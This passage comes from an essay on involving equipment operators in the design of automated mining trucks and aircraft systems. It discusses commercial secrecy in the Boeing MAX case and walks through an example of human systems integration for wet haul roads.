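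Most of these changes resulted from the crashes and the official inquiries, not from pilots' earlier complaints. The disclosure law should help regulators ask better questions, but it does not ensure that line pilots help test the answers.

### Why knowledge gets lost on the way

One explanation, for which the evidence is mixed, is that operators have too few seats on the committees that write rules. The 2013 aviation group listed 34 members. Eight worked for aircraft manufacturers and two represented the pilots' union, one of them as a co-chair. Some of the airlines' representatives were also captains, and two other members, Sarter and Woods, were researchers who had surveyed pilots about automation surprises. Pilots' experience was therefore well represented, but the group still left most design changes for the longer term.

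In mining, the explanation is plausible but largely untested. According to the introduction to ISO's draft of the general machine standard, employees and trade unions, among others, had "the possibility to participate" in writing it, but this does not show whether any did. In the United States, a working group of MSHRAC, which advises NIOSH on mine safety research, included the safety directors of two unions. But NIOSH does research, not rulemaking, and a union's safety director may never have worked with a driverless truck. Attendance lists and records of who proposed each change would be better evidence.

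Operators may also find it hard to check what a standard requires. ISO charges 181 Swiss francs for the 47-page ISO 17757. A manufacturer can easily afford that, but few water-cart drivers would pay it to find out whether their trucks comply.

The evidence on commercial secrecy is stronger, although much of it comes from one case. In a 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. Boeing also had a commercial reason to avoid simulator training for the MAX, because it had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. In mining, the scant information that comes with software updates can also leave operators unaware of what has changed, which makes it harder for them to recognise a new fault and describe it usefully.

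The best-supported explanation is that training is easier to change than equipment. An airline can add a lesson within months, while a new display must be designed, tested, approved and installed across a whole fleet. The 2013 working group reported that approvals took too long and that the low accident rate made it very hard to justify the cost of further safety changes. It recommended training first and simpler modes later.

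Retraining pilots before changing the equipment is reasonable if the change eventually comes. Pilots need help with the aircraft they fly today, and retraining may be all that anyone can do for an old fleet. But a training programme can make the problem seem solved. Mode confusion persisted between 1996 and 2013 despite the extra training, which suggests training alone was not enough.

A simpler possibility is that some designers never consult drivers. NIOSH looked at haul-truck safety technology in 2020, after talking to people in the industry, surveying existing products and analysing fatal accidents. It concluded that much of the work took place in isolation, and cited technology developed "without consideration for the users" as an example. This broad judgement about the industry does not show how often designers failed to consult drivers, but it fits the complaints about the ore train's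 new control screens.

### Human systems integration

Haight and Burgess-Limerick recommend that mining companies adopt human systems integration, a method of analyzing and testing people's work at every stage of engineering. It covers staffing, personnel selection, training, equipment design, safety and health. Considering these together helps mainly because a decision about one often affects another. A complicated screen, for example, may save money on design but require more training and more staff.

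For a mine that wants to replace its truck drivers, the method might deal with wet roads as follows:

1. **Analysis.** Before ordering the trucks, the team asks which tasks will disappear. Drivers and water-cart operators explain that truck drivers slow down for wet ramps and warn each other by radio.
2. **Requirements.** The team turns this into a requirement, for instance that the trucks must slow down within two minutes of a ramp becoming slippery.
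3. **Design.** The supplier proposes a solution, such as a button in the water cart that lowers the speed limit on the ramp. Drivers and control-room operators try a prototype.
4. **Testing.** The real users work through a simulated rainstorm while a network fault competes for their attention. If the trucks slow down too late, the design has to change.
5. **Operation.** After the trucks arrive, the mine keeps measuring how long they take to slow down.

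The two-minute limit is invented, but under a requirement like it, a supplier that failed the agreed test would not have delivered what the mine ordered. That would be harder to put aside than a driver's complaint about wet roads.

Other industries already have similar requirements. Managers of US military programmes must plan for human systems integration from the start, and their engineers must have users check a system's features and usability often during development. Since 1993, the FAA has required human factors work on the systems it buys for itself. This order does not cover airliners, so the 737 MAX is not evidence that the method fails. An Australian standard from 2016 sets comparable requirements for railway engineering.

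Good evidence that the method works is also scarce. A 2009 US Air Force handbook puts its cost at 2% to 4.2% of a system's price and the return at 40 to 60 times the investment. For a $100 million system, this would mean spending $2 million to $4.2 million and gaining $80 million to $252 million. The handbook exists to promote the method, and a mine should not count on a similar return, though one this large might be possible for military equipment that stays in service for decades. Haight and Burgess-Limerick do not give results from a mine that has used the whole process.

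Asking users what they think is only part of the method. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, advises designers to set objective criteria instead of relying on users' opinions. This seems wise, because haul-truck drivers judged their dispatch software differently in writing than in discussion. The results of a timed test with realistic interruptions would be harder to misread than either set of opinions.

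In *Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems*, Chirgwin (2026) argues that existing human factors methods miss the case where an operator understands a situation perfectly but is unsure whether they are allowed to act. Chirgwin proposes an index that would rate how clear operators' authority is, whether they can sustain the mental workload, and whether they feel safe raising concerns. The index is untested, and the paper illustrates it with an invented control room. But it addresses a real difficulty for operators in places such as British Columbia, where the law makes them responsible for safe commands. A control-room operator who suspects that a ramp is slippery needs to know that nobody will punish them for slowing 25 trucks.

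Mining companies could make this work compulsory for their suppliers without waiting for ISO or a regulator. They could require each supplier to submit a plan for human systems integration with its bid, and refuse to accept a system until their own operators have tested it. Large companies, or several buying together, would have the most influence. A small mine that buys a few trucks may have to accept the product as it is, so binding rules would probably matter most to its workers.
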